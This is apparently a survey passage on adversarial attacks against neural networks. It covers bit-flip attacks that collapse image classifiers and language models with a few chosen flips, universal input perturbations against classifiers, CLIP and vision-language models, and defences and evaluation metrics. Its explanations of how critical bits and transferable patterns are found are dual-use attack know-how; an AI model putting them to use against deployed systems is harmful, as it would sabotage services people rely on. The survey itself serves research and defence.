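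Each layer an error passes through can also amplify it. Galil and colleagues note that this growth cannot exceed the product of the largest factors by which each later layer can amplify a change. An early error has more layers ahead of it, so its limit can be higher. Because the limit shows only how far an error could grow, Galil and colleagues offer it as motivation and rely on their experiments for evidence.

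The rule is weaker for networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Rakin and colleagues report that the most damaging flips in ResNets, which have these connections, were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

Language models, which are stacks of similar blocks, also vary in whether limiting flips to the early blocks makes an attack stronger. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Galil and colleagues needed two sign flips to reduce accuracy to 0% when they chose weights by size from the first five blocks, and seven when they chose from the whole model. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, 30 flips in the first five blocks removed only 2.3% of the accuracy, whereas 14 flips chosen from all the blocks removed 100%.

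### Language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so an early error can spoil everything after it. Two bit flips made Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking repeat one stock sentence over and over, and its accuracy on 50 mathematics questions fell from 78% to 0%. A score of 0% on only 50 questions is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 6%, but the repetition leaves little doubt that the model was broken.

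The result is surprising because this model is a "mixture of experts", in which each block contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The two flips were in different experts, which most tokens would bypass. A related test on the same model suggests an explanation. Galil and colleagues flipped an exponent bit in an expert that handled only about 4% of the tokens, and the answer was gibberish from the first word. The expert had processed part of the question, and the model uses its stored results for the question whenever it writes a new token.

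Exponent flips did more damage than sign flips in all three language models that Galil and colleagues tested. One well-chosen exponent flip reduced each model's accuracy to 0%.

Quantization does not prevent such a collapse. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes an earlier attack, GenBFA, which reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 67.3% to 0% with three bit flips. GenBFA finds the layer most sensitive to changes, then tests smaller and smaller groups of weights within it.

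In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) reduced the number of flips to one. They score each weight by multiplying its gradient by the largest change a flip can make while keeping the weight within its layer's normal range. The range limit rules out the enormous values that exponent flips often produce, which can crash the program or reveal the attack. They then try the 100 highest-scoring flips one by one.

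Guo and colleagues tested seven models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, stored in a 16-bit floating-point format, on four-choice questions. Accuracy before the attack was between 53% and 77%, and the best single flip reduced it to 0% in every model. They used only 100 questions per model and report the best of three runs, but sampling error is very unlikely to explain such a large drop.

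The marking method explains most of the apparent conflict between an accuracy of 0% on four-choice questions, where chance is 25%, and Rakin and colleagues' finding that bit flips could not push accuracy below chance. Guo and colleagues accept only an exact match with the right answer, so a model that no longer outputs any of the four letters scores 0%. An equally broken model would score about 25% under the more lenient marking that Wang and colleagues seem to have used.

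Each of the seven models had between 8 and 53 critical bits among the 100 candidates. Flipping any one of them could take accuracy below 25%. The number did not rise or fall steadily with model size. The smallest model had 53, one with 4 billion parameters had 15, and the largest had 40.

Quantization made critical bits much rarer. When Guo and colleagues allowed flips only in 8-bit weights, they found two critical bits in each of six models and none in the seventh, Gemma3-12B, whose accuracy took five flips to fall to 4%. But quantized models usually keep a few small groups of parameters in floating point. When Guo and colleagues also allowed flips in these parameters, they found 22 critical bits in Gemma3-12B. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) also finds that flips in the high-precision parameters of quantized models do far more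 damage than flips in the 8-bit weights.

Choosing by size alone worked badly in an independent test. In each of three 8-bit language models, Wang and colleagues flipped the 64 bits that Galil and colleagues' simplest method ranked highest, one at a time. Each of the 64 flips reduced accuracy by less than 10% in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, as did 63 of the 64 in Mistral-7B. The original results came from other models and usually from several flips together, so this test doesn't refute them.

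The number format may also be part of the reason. The argument for targeting large weights depends on a sign flip turning *w* into −*w*, as it does in floating point. In Wang and colleagues' 8-bit format, flipping a weight's top bit changes it by the same amount whichever weight in the layer is chosen, so a large weight is no better a target than a small one in the same layer unless the curvature is higher for the large weight.

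More elaborate methods did better, but none was best on every model. The bits AttentionBreaker found were very damaging in Llama and Mistral, but all were harmless in Gemma. Rakin and colleagues' search found three bits in Gemma that each destroyed at least half of the accuracy when flipped.

A failed attack is poor evidence that a model is robust. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which 500 sign flips left Qwen-1.8B with 94% accuracy at classifying text as positive or negative. Their own method reduced its accuracy to 0% with one flip.

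Random flips can also hit critical bits. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials of random flips in OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. In 26 of them, the model became drastically worse at predicting ordinary text. In some of those 26, one of the many flipped bits alone reproduced the collapse.

### Protecting the critical bits

If flipping a few bits causes most of the accuracy loss, protecting those bits should help. Galil and colleagues propose keeping several copies of the most important sign bits, or storing those bits with an error-correcting code. They tested this against Rakin and colleagues' search. The table gives the average RAD for attacks of one to ten flips, with protection for the weights that Galil and colleagues' method ranks as most critical.

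| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% of weights protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| ViT-Base | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |

Protecting 100 weights in ResNet-18 or 250 in ResNet-50 clearly weakened the attack, and protecting 1% of the weights stopped it almost completely in three of the four networks. MobileNetV2 still lost 44% of its accuracy on average, so Galil and colleagues overstate the result when they write that protecting 1% "nullifies" the attack on every model.

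A defender who protects the weights that one method ranks highest may leave other critical bits exposed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many of the critical bits that Guo and colleagues found were in a single group of weights near the start of the model. When they excluded that group, they still found 18 bits elsewhere that each reduced accuracy to nearly zero when flipped alone. Protecting 1% of the weights in a model this size would mean protecting about 80 million of them. Galil and colleagues tested their defence only on image classifiers.

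## How much accuracy can one perturbation added to every input destroy?

One faint pattern added to every image can destroy more than 90% of an image classifier's accuracy if the attacker computes the pattern using that classifier. The damage to other classifiers is usually smaller and varies widely with the network and the images. Models that write captions or answer questions about pictures are also vulnerable, but most lose less accuracy.

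### The first universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced these patterns in 2016. Their algorithm uses a set of example images to build a pattern that changes most images' labels while staying within a size limit. It starts with a blank pattern and goes through the images one at a time, checking whether adding the current pattern changes the image's label. If the label stays the same, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would push the image across the decision boundary, which is the border between two labels in the space of all possible images, and adds that change to the pattern. If the pattern is now too big, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest pattern within the limit. After several passes through the set, the pattern usually works on most of the images, but this isn't guaranteed, because a change that helps with one image can undo the effect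 on another.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a pattern for each of six ImageNet networks, using 10,000 training images, or about ten for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The patterns changed no pixel value by more than 10 out of 255, but they changed the predicted labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of the 50,000 validation images. These rates were within two percentage points of those on the training images, so the patterns hardly depended on the particular images used to compute them. For GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of the predicted labels on the validation set.

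These are fooling rates, which measure how often predicted labels change, not how much accuracy falls. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) reports both measures for a newer algorithm. On a ResNet-50, the perturbation changed 93.9% of the predicted labels and reduced accuracy from 73% to 5.7%, an RAD of 92%. GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 69% to 9.8%, an RAD of 86%.

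Results outside ImageNet were more varied. Accuracy fell from 89% to 28.9% for a network that identifies land use in satellite images, and from 99% to 0.2% for one that reads the sign-language alphabet, far below the 3.4% expected from guessing among 29 classes. An input pattern can push accuracy below chance more easily than bit flips can, presumably because it leaves the network intact, so the attacker can use the network's abilities to steer images away from their correct labels.

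### Why one pattern works on most images

Every image has a shortest path to the decision boundary. If the directions of these paths were unrelated, no single pattern could do much better than random noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise would have to be a vector about 20,000 units long to change the label of a typical ImageNet photograph. Their universal pattern is 2,000 units long.

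The estimate for noise comes from a known result:

length of noise needed ≈ √*d* × shortest distance to the boundary

where *d* is the number of pixel values. For an image with about 150,000 values, √*d* is nearly 400, so the shortest distance must be about 50. A universal pattern is therefore around 40 times as long as the best perturbation for a single image, but only a tenth as long as the noise that would have the same effect.

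To test whether the shortest paths share directions, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the paths for many images in one matrix and computed its singular values, which show how many independent directions the matrix effectively contains. The values fell quickly, so most of the paths lie close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the images have. A random vector from the top 100 of these dimensions changed the labels of 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space and 85% for the algorithm's own pattern. Shared directions therefore explain part of the effect, and the rest comes from choosing a good direction among them. The experiment does not explain why networks develop these shared directions.

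A network can have many universal patterns. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the order of the example images, the algorithm produced different patterns that were almost perpendicular to one another as vectors. A network trained to resist one pattern may therefore still be vulnerable to the others.

The pattern pushed GoogLeNet's predictions for images from most classes towards a few "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of image space. Sun and colleagues favour another explanation, that the pattern has features so strong that the network responds to it as the picture and to the photograph as noise.

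### From one network to another

An attacker who cannot obtain the victim network can compute a pattern on another network, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the victim. The table gives the fooling rates that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured. Each column covers one pattern, with the fooling rate on the network used to compute it in bold.

| Network attacked | VGG-19 pattern | VGG-16 pattern | ResNet-152 pattern | GoogLeNet pattern | CaffeNet pattern | VGG-F pattern |
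|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | **77.8%** | 73.1% | 45.5% | 39.8% | 39.9% | 42.1% |
| VGG-16 | 73.5% | **78.3%** | 47.0% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 42.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 58.0% | 63.4% | **84.0%** | 45.5% | 48.0% | 47.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 53.6% | 56.5% | 50.5% | **78.9%** | 47.7% | 48.4% |
| CaffeNet | 57.2% | 55.8% | 46.3% | 43.8% | **93.3%** | 71.8% |
| VGG-F | 64.0% | 63.4% | 46.3% | 46.2% | 74.0% | **93.7%** |

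On average, the patterns fooled the networks they were built for 84% of the time and the other networks 52% of the time. Transfer worked best between networks with similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. Transfer between two networks could also be stronger in one direction than the other. The VGG-16 pattern fooled VGG-F 63.4% of the time, but the VGG-F pattern fooled VGG-16 only 42.1% of the time.

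Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that a pattern computed on VGG-19 will probably fool an unknown network. This held for the other five networks in the table, though only barely for GoogLeNet. But all six are convolutional networks, which use sliding kernels, and all learned from the same ImageNet photographs. An unknown network could differ in both architecture and training data.

### Patterns computed without any images

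Later researchers found that an attacker doesn't need example images. The first such method, Fast Feature Fool, adjusts a pattern to make the outputs of a network's layers as high as possible, in order to mask the network's response to any real image. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) reports that the method's fooling rates on four ImageNet networks were between 44% and 81%.

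Lee and colleagues improved on this by using the pattern itself as a source of images. They noticed that a network classifies different parts of a pattern as different objects. One network labelled a whole pattern "safe", but smaller pieces of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Their method crops pieces from the unfinished pattern with some noise added, enlarges them, and rotates, rescales or shuffles them. It then attacks these pieces as if they were ordinary images, giving more weight to those that the current pattern affects least. The resulting patterns fooled the networks used to make them 81–96% of the time.

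Patterns made without images were weaker on the network they were made on but transferred better to others. Lee and colleagues compared their image-free method with SGA-UAP, a strong method that uses ImageNet images, on five convolutional networks. SGA-UAP's patterns averaged 95.9% on their own networks and 63.9% on the other four, whereas the image-free patterns averaged 90.0% and 70.4%. One image-free pattern even worked slightly better on VGG-16 (88.6%) than on the ResNet-152 it was made on (85.7%). The most damaging pattern for one network may therefore not be the best choice against an unknown one.

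Another way to improve transfer is to stop the pattern from depending on one fixed network. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this by repeatedly adjusting the surrogate's weights and the training images while computing the pattern. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses no surrogate. It changes a few pixels of the pattern at a time, tries both adding and subtracting the change, and keeps whichever version alters more of the victim's labels.

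### Vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them as a sequence. Methods for computing such a pattern that were designed for convolutional networks can fail badly on transformers. Lee and colleagues computed a pattern on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and it changed 86.6% of that network's labels but only 13.9% of the labels assigned by DeiT3, a transformer. A pattern they computed on DeiT3 changed only 9.5% of DeiT3's labels, but an average of 43.1% on five older convolutional networks.

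Lee and colleagues suspect that this weakness is inherent in existing universal attacks, whether or not they use images. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) likewise notes that attacks focused on convolutional networks have limits on transformers. But *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a single pattern that transfers between several transformers for analysing tissue images. It changes the network's internal description of each image as much as possible, rather than exciting the layers. The low rates on DeiT3 therefore seem to come mainly from the choice of attack, and are weak evidence that transformers are robust.

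### One pattern against many CLIP models

Huang and colleagues use a similar objective in X-Transfer, their attack on CLIP models. A CLIP model has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training makes a picture's embedding similar to its caption's embedding. To classify a photograph, the model compares the photograph's embedding with those of phrases like "an image of a dog" and picks the closest. It can classify images into any list of classes without further training.

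X-Transfer looks for a pattern that makes each image's embedding as different as possible from what it was before. The attacker therefore needs no labels, and doesn't need to know what the victim will use the encoder for. The pattern has to work on many surrogate encoders, but computing with all of them at every step would be slow. X-Transfer uses only a quarter of the pool at a time, and picks the encoders with the highest scores:

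score of encoder *i* = *R*ᵢ + √(2 ln *n* / *n*ᵢ)

*R*ᵢ is a running average of how similar the embeddings remain when the pattern is added, so it is high for encoders that the pattern doesn't yet fool. The second term favours encoders that the method has rarely used. In that term, *n*ᵢ is the number of times the method has used encoder *i*, and *n* is the total for all encoders.

Huang and colleagues computed patterns using pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders and tested them on nine others. The table gives the average RAD of the nine encoders on eight datasets, with the patterns limited to 12/255.

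| Dataset | Number of classes | 1 surrogate | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures of objects) | 100 | 88.3% | 97.5% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 43 | 72.3% | 89.3% | 88.6% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures of objects) | 10 | 72.7% | 86.6% | 86.9% | 87.6% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 101 | 49.9% | 74.8% | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 397 | 27.6% | 50.7% | 64.1% | 65.0% |
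| Stanford Cars (car models) | 196 | 26.3% | 52.1% | 60.0% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,000 | 31.2% | 56.0% | 62.8% | 63.4% |
| STL-10 (pictures of objects) | 10 | 19.2% | 46.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |
| Average | | 48.4% | 69.2% | 73.6% | 75.6% |

X-Transfer is a big improvement on the best earlier attack compared, which averaged 51.6%. Accuracy fell by 80% or more on four datasets and by 65% or less on the other four, so the 75.6% average isn't typical of any of them. If an encoder started at 95% on STL-10, an RAD of 57.1% would leave it at about 41%, which is still far better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, X-Transfer removes almost all of the accuracy.

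The number of classes doesn't explain the spread. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 both have ten classes, nine of them the same, but their RADs are 87.6% and 57.1%. Image quality may be part of the reason. CIFAR pictures are 32 pixels wide and become blurry when enlarged for a CLIP encoder, so they have little fine detail to compete with the pattern. STL-10 pictures are three times as wide. The road-sign pictures, for which the RAD was also high, are often tiny too.

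Dominant labels appear here as well. With the pattern added, one of the nine encoders labelled 99.2% of CIFAR-100 pictures "ray" (the fish) and 87.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures "ship". On ImageNet, its most common label was "jay", at only 18.0%. The pattern determined the label almost regardless of the picture on the CIFAR datasets, but on ImageNet the picture still had a lot of influence.

### What a bigger pool adds

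Increasing the number of surrogates from 16 to 64 raised the average RAD by 6.4 percentage points. The gain was 14.3 points for SUN397 and 12.5 for Stanford Cars, but only 0.3 for CIFAR-100, where accuracy was already close to chance. Most of the improvement came from the first doubling, from 16 to 32. Going from 32 to 64 added 2.0 points on average and 0.6 on ImageNet.

The pools also differ in the kinds of encoders they contain. A quarter of the encoders in the pool of 16 are ResNets, an older convolutional design, while the bigger pools consist mostly of transformers, and the pool of 64 includes some very large ones. Huang and colleagues found that patterns computed on ResNets worked poorly against transformers, but patterns computed on transformers could transfer to ResNets. Some of the gain from a bigger pool may therefore come from better surrogates rather than more of them.

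Having a varied pool of encoders matters much more to X-Transfer's success than choosing cleverly from it. When Huang and colleagues picked encoders from the pool of 16 at random, the average RAD was 66.9%, far above the 48.4% for a single surrogate and only 2.3 points lower than with scores that reward encoders for being hard to fool. They nevertheless say that this reward is the main reason for X-Transfer's success. The objective matters too. With the more specialised objective of an earlier attack, a pool of 16 reached only 48.2%, slightly less than that attack achieved with a single surrogate.

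None of the nine test encoders was in the pool, but some had close relatives there. For example, one was a large transformer trained on the DataComp dataset with the CLIPA recipe, and all three pools contain a smaller encoder trained on the same data with the same recipe. The five encoders from OpenAI had no such relative, because no surrogate was trained on OpenAI's private data. Separate results for those five would better indicate how the attack would do against an unfamiliar model.

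### Captions and questions

Many models that answer questions about pictures encode the image with CLIP and pass the result to a language model. Huang and colleagues tested the same pattern on four of these vision-language models, all from 2023. The table gives the relative loss of score for the pool of 64. Caption scores measure how closely the captions match ones written by people, so a 50% loss does not mean that half the captions were wrong.

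| Model | Image encoder | COCO captions | Flickr captions | OK-VQA questions | VizWiz questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | EVA-CLIP | 64.1% | 52.8% | 53.7% | 67.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP | 28.6% | 25.7% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI CLIP | 53.3% | 46.8% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI CLIP | 29.6% | 24.7% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

The average of these 16 results is 38%, about half of the average for classification. BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 share an image encoder, but BLIP2 lost more than twice as much on captions and about 17 times as much on the VizWiz questions. An encoder's vulnerability is therefore a poor predictor of how much the whole system will lose. The two systems differ in their language model, how it connects to the encoder, and their image resolution, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

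On the VizWiz questions, all four models lost slightly less accuracy with the pool of 64 surrogates than with the pool of 32. For MiniGPT-4, an older pattern computed on an ordinary ImageNet classifier did more damage (8.7%) than any version of X-Transfer.

Universal patterns can do more damage to such models than these figures show. Huang and colleagues also computed patterns that push every image towards a sentence the attacker chooses. Averaged over ten sentences, these caused greater losses on COCO captions in three of the four models. OpenFlamingo, for instance, lost 70.7% instead of 53.3%. Evidently, an attack that replaces the embedding's meaning with a specific one can do more damage than an attack that aims only to disrupt the embedding.

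In *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026), patterns transferred less well between datasets than between models, probably because the datasets contain different kinds of images. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that transfer between models is also limited in some cases, particularly when the size limit on the perturbation is small.

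### Models trained to resist

One defence is to train a network on correctly labelled images that contain universal patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this with ten patterns on VGG-F, then computed a new pattern for the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. When they repeated the procedure, it rose to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

Sun and colleagues had more success with a method that doesn't use universal patterns in training. They had noticed that, in a network's later layers, a universal pattern concentrates the activity in a few neurons. Their method alters ordinary images to have the same effect, then trains the network to label these images correctly. It needs at most 5% of the original training data and lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points.

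Testing this defence only against patterns computed for the undefended networks overstates how well it works. Sun and colleagues attacked six networks with patterns designed to make the network predict one chosen label. Average accuracy under attack was 12% before the defence and 67% after it. When they computed new patterns for the defended networks, accuracy fell to 49%, which is still a big improvement on 12%.

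The defence was also less consistent against patterns that aim for any wrong label. It raised average accuracy from 9% to 63%, but the defended VGG-19 reached only 36.9%, and the patterns still changed 55.9% of its labels. These patterns came from the undefended networks, so patterns made against the defended networks might do more damage.

The same caution applies to CLIP. Huang and colleagues tested two encoders that other researchers had hardened through adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images. The X-Transfer pattern caused an average RAD of only 6.6% in one and 13.4% in the other. This is impressive because the pattern's limit was 12/255, while the training had covered changes of only up to 2/255. However, the pattern was computed only on ordinary encoders, so the test shows that patterns from ordinary models transfer poorly to hardened ones. A pattern computed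 on the hardened encoders themselves could be much more effective.

Some other defences have been less effective. Lee and colleagues found that compressing images as JPEGs, which discards fine detail, reduced their pattern's fooling rate on ResNet-152 from 85.7% to 58.6%. *LAMP* (2026), an attack on models that compare several images, had success rates of 70.2% and 69.2% against two published defences.

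Encoders that resist faint patterns also don't necessarily resist other universal changes. Huang and colleagues attacked the two hardened CLIP encoders with a patch, which covers part of every image with the same visible design instead of slightly changing all the pixels. The average RAD was about 96% for both, the same as for ordinary encoders.

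## How should the damage be set against the size of the attack?

An attack that removes 90% of a network's accuracy with two bit flips is more severe than one that needs 200 flips to do the same. Researchers therefore report damage together with the attack's budget, which is the number of flips or the limit on the change to the input. They can fix the budget and measure the damage, or set a target level of damage and measure the budget needed to reach it. The choice affects which network looks more robust and which attack looks stronger.

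### Fixed budgets and fixed goals

Research on universal perturbations usually fixes the maximum size of the attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, for example, let each pixel value change by up to 10 out of 255 and reported how many labels changed. Rakin and colleagues instead fixed the damage and counted the bit flips their search needed to push accuracy below 11% on CIFAR-10 or 0.2% on ImageNet, both just above chance.

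Comparing attacks at a fixed budget shows what an attacker with known limits could do, but the comparison may not hold at other budgets. Galil and colleagues compared several attacks on an 8-bit ViT-Base. After five flips, the RAD was 30.1% for Rakin and colleagues' search and 5.1% for ZeBRA, a search that uses synthetic images instead of real ones, a ratio of about six. After ten flips, the figures were 90.9% and 45.8%, a ratio of about two. With a large enough budget, most attacks come close to the maximum damage. Levy and colleagues report the RAD at 1, 15, 35, 70 and 140 flips, and one of their methods does much less damage than the others at first but almost as much by 140 flips. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of success rates for attacks on images, because an attack's success rate can be high at one size limit and low at another.

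A fixed goal avoids this ceiling, but the choice of goal can also change the ranking. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* compares a new attack with three older ones in 24 combinations of network and simulated memory. In all 24, the new attack reached chance accuracy more often than any older attack. When the goal was only an RAD of 10%, one older attack did better than the new one in four combinations, and another did better in one.

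Some attacks never reach the goal. In the same paper, each run on a language model stops after 64 flips. On the most resistant of the four language models, the median among successful runs was 24 flips. Counting the failed runs as "more than 64" would raise the median, so reports should give the success rate along with the number of flips.

Galil and colleagues mix two kinds of result in their table for language models. For most attacks, they list the first number of flips that removed at least 90% of the accuracy. For attacks that never reached 90%, they list the damage at some larger number of flips. An entry of "4 flips, 95.3%" therefore means that the attack first passed the 90% threshold at 4 flips, while "30 flips, 2.3%" means that it never reached the threshold and had removed only 2.3% of the accuracy at 30 flips.

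### How the stopping point changes a comparison

In *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) measured how much the goal matters. They ran Rakin and colleagues' search on two small image classifiers, ResNet-20 and VGG-11, with 8-bit weights and a clean accuracy of about 88% on CIFAR-10. The result varies with the weights and with the images that guide the search, so they trained each network five times from different random starting weights and attacked each trained copy five times with different sets of 256 images.

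The table gives the average number of flips over the 25 attacks on each network. The brackets show the lowest and highest averages for a single trained copy.

| Accuracy reached | ResNet-20 | VGG-11 | VGG-11 / ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.8 (1.6–3.6) | 3.4 (3.0–4.0) | 1.2 |
| 50% | 5.0 (2.4–6.6) | 7.6 (6.6–9.0) | 1.5 |
| 25% | 8.5 (3.6–12.4) | 15.4 (13.2–19.6) | 1.8 |
| 11% | 19.0 (7.0–27.4) | 73.0 (42.6–113.2) | 3.8 |

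VGG-11 looks almost four times as robust as ResNet-20 when the goal is the usual 11%, but the two differ by less than one flip when the goal is 75%.

Most of the flips came when the networks were already close to useless. On VGG-11, 79% of the flips only lowered accuracy from 25% to 11%. Most of the variation in the number of flips also came from this range. For the most resistant copy of VGG-11, the five attacks needed an average of 20 flips to reach 25% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 4, and an average of 113 to reach 11%, with a standard deviation of 52.

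Hector and colleagues doubt that an attacker would make the extra flips, since the model is already unacceptable at 25%. Real fault attacks can usually cause only a limited number of faults, partly because some systems detect them. Hector and colleagues recommend that researchers either fix a budget or report several goals, as in the table.

Easier goals don't remove all the variation. One copy of ResNet-20 needed the fewest flips at every goal. It needed only 7 to reach 11%, while the other four copies needed between 19 and 27. Testing only this copy would have made ResNet-20 look far more fragile than it usually is.

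Training settings can also affect how many flips an attack needs. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the weights. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 made no difference for ResNet-20. For VGG-11, the attack needed almost 20 more flips to reduce accuracy to 20%, but there was little effect for goals above 40%. If a defence adds 20 flips, a researcher has to rule out that a different training run would have done the same.

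Reported flip counts can differ widely even for the same model. *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (2020) gives two averages for VGG-11, 56.6 flips and 16.4. When Hector and colleagues ran the original code, they got about 56. The model released for others to check needs only 10 flips, but its weights are unusual. All are close to zero except one per layer, which has an absolute value of about 3. This large weight sets the layer's scale, so flipping the top bit of any other weight changes the other weight's value by about 3, far more than its original size.

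### When the search misses better flips

A count of flips also depends on how good the search is. Hector and colleagues tested this on two networks that recognise handwritten digits. One was fully connected, meaning every number in a layer feeds into every number in the next. The other had the same layers with a convolutional layer in front. In both, the standard search put almost all its flips in the last layer.

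Hector and colleagues then allowed flips only in the first layer. On the network with the convolutional layer, this restricted attack cut accuracy to 20% with over 50 fewer flips than the standard search needed. Because the standard search never tests combinations, it can miss early-layer flips that do more damage together.

The same restriction weakened the attack on the purely fully connected network, where it needed about 40 more flips to reduce accuracy to 50%. The standard search can therefore be far from optimal on a mostly fully connected network, but always attacking the first layer does not solve the problem.

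### Damage curves and their averages

Researchers can plot accuracy against budget instead of choosing one budget or one goal. For bit flips, a single run of a step-by-step search gives the whole curve, because they can measure accuracy after each flip.

A curve is hard to fit in a table, so Galil and colleagues also report its average. They call the RAD after *k* flips AR(*k*), and define the mean accuracy reduction over 1 to *N* flips as:

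mAR(*N*) = [AR(1) + AR(2) + … + AR(*N*)] / *N*

In ShuffleNetV2, flipping the signs of the largest weights in the first ten layers gave an RAD of 93.9% after one flip, 99.6% after two and 99.6% after three. The average is:

mAR(3) = (93.9 + 99.6 + 99.6) / 3 = 97.7%

When Galil and colleagues chose the largest weights from the whole network, the three values were 0.13%, 0.15% and 0.24%, so their mean, mAR(3), was only 0.17%.

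This average is higher for attacks that work early, because damage from the first flip counts in every term. But very different curves can have the same average. Suppose one attack does nothing for five flips and then removes all the accuracy with the sixth, while another removes half the accuracy with its first flip and does no more damage. Both have an mAR(10) of 50%. The second attack scores higher on mAR(5), at 50% to 0%, but the first scores higher on mAR(20), at 75% to 50%.

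The average can also hide a flip that undoes some of the damage. When Galil and colleagues attacked only the first layer of ShuffleNetV2, the RAD was 59.5% after one flip, 53.7% after two and 82.4% after three. The mAR(3) of 65.2% doesn't show that the second flip reduced the damage.

Chance accuracy limits mAR just as it limits RAD, which makes some of Galil and colleagues' results puzzling. They attacked language models that choose between two answers, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. On that task, DistilBERT started at 91.2% accuracy and had an mAR(10) of 83.1%, so its accuracy under attack averaged about 15%. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy, an RAD of only 45%. Either the flips made the model choose the wrong answer most of the time, or the scoring counted other outputs as wrong. Galil and colleagues don't explain the result.

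For input perturbations, the budget ε can take any value, so the counterpart of mAR is an area under the curve:

area = ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to the largest budget considered

A small area means accuracy falls quickly. Cinà and colleagues point out that the area also depends on clean accuracy, so it is an unfair way to compare models whose clean accuracies differ. mAR largely avoids this problem because it divides each loss of accuracy by clean accuracy.

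An attack that computes a separate perturbation for each image can produce the whole curve at once. It looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify each image, and the accuracy at budget ε is the share of images that need a perturbation larger than ε. This doesn't work for a universal perturbation, because one pattern must work for all the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew their curve by scaling a single pattern, computed for a length of 2,000, up or down. A pattern computed for another length might do more damage at that length than their curve suggests.

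Accuracy curves for different networks often cross. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all trained to resist attacks, by their accuracy against perturbations computed separately for each image. Seventeen of the 20 moved at least five places in the ranking as the limit on the perturbation's length varied.

In one pair of networks, the first had 71.1% accuracy at the usual perturbation limit and the second had 58.9%, but the second did better against larger perturbations. To compare whole curves, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each network's curve by the area for an imaginary network that, on each image, resists perturbation as well as the best of the 20 networks. The first network scored 59.5% and the second 60.4%. They add that the area can't be used to tell whether a network is stronger against small or large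 perturbations, so users still need to decide which sizes matter to them.

### Why flips and pixels have no exchange rate

None of these methods can measure the size of bit flips and pixel changes on a common scale. A bit-flip attack changes a few weights a lot, while a universal perturbation changes nearly every pixel value a little. The bit-flip attack is therefore far smaller by the share of values changed (13 flips are 0.000014% of the weight bits in Rakin and colleagues' ResNet-18) but far larger by the size of the biggest single change.

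Even a single bit flip can do more or less damage depending on which parameter it hits. In the ResNet-18 tested in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, a random flip in the few high-precision parameters lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, and a random flip in the 8-bit weights lowered it by a median of zero. In Hector and colleagues' attacks on VGG-11, the first layer received 22% of the flips and accounted for 51% of the damage, while the fully connected layers at the end received 13% and accounted for 2%.

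Input perturbations don't have one natural unit either. Scionis and colleagues tested two networks. When no pixel value could change by more than 8/255, the first kept 66.5% accuracy and the second 35.5%. When they instead limited the sum of all the changes, the first kept 9.1% and the second 52.0%.

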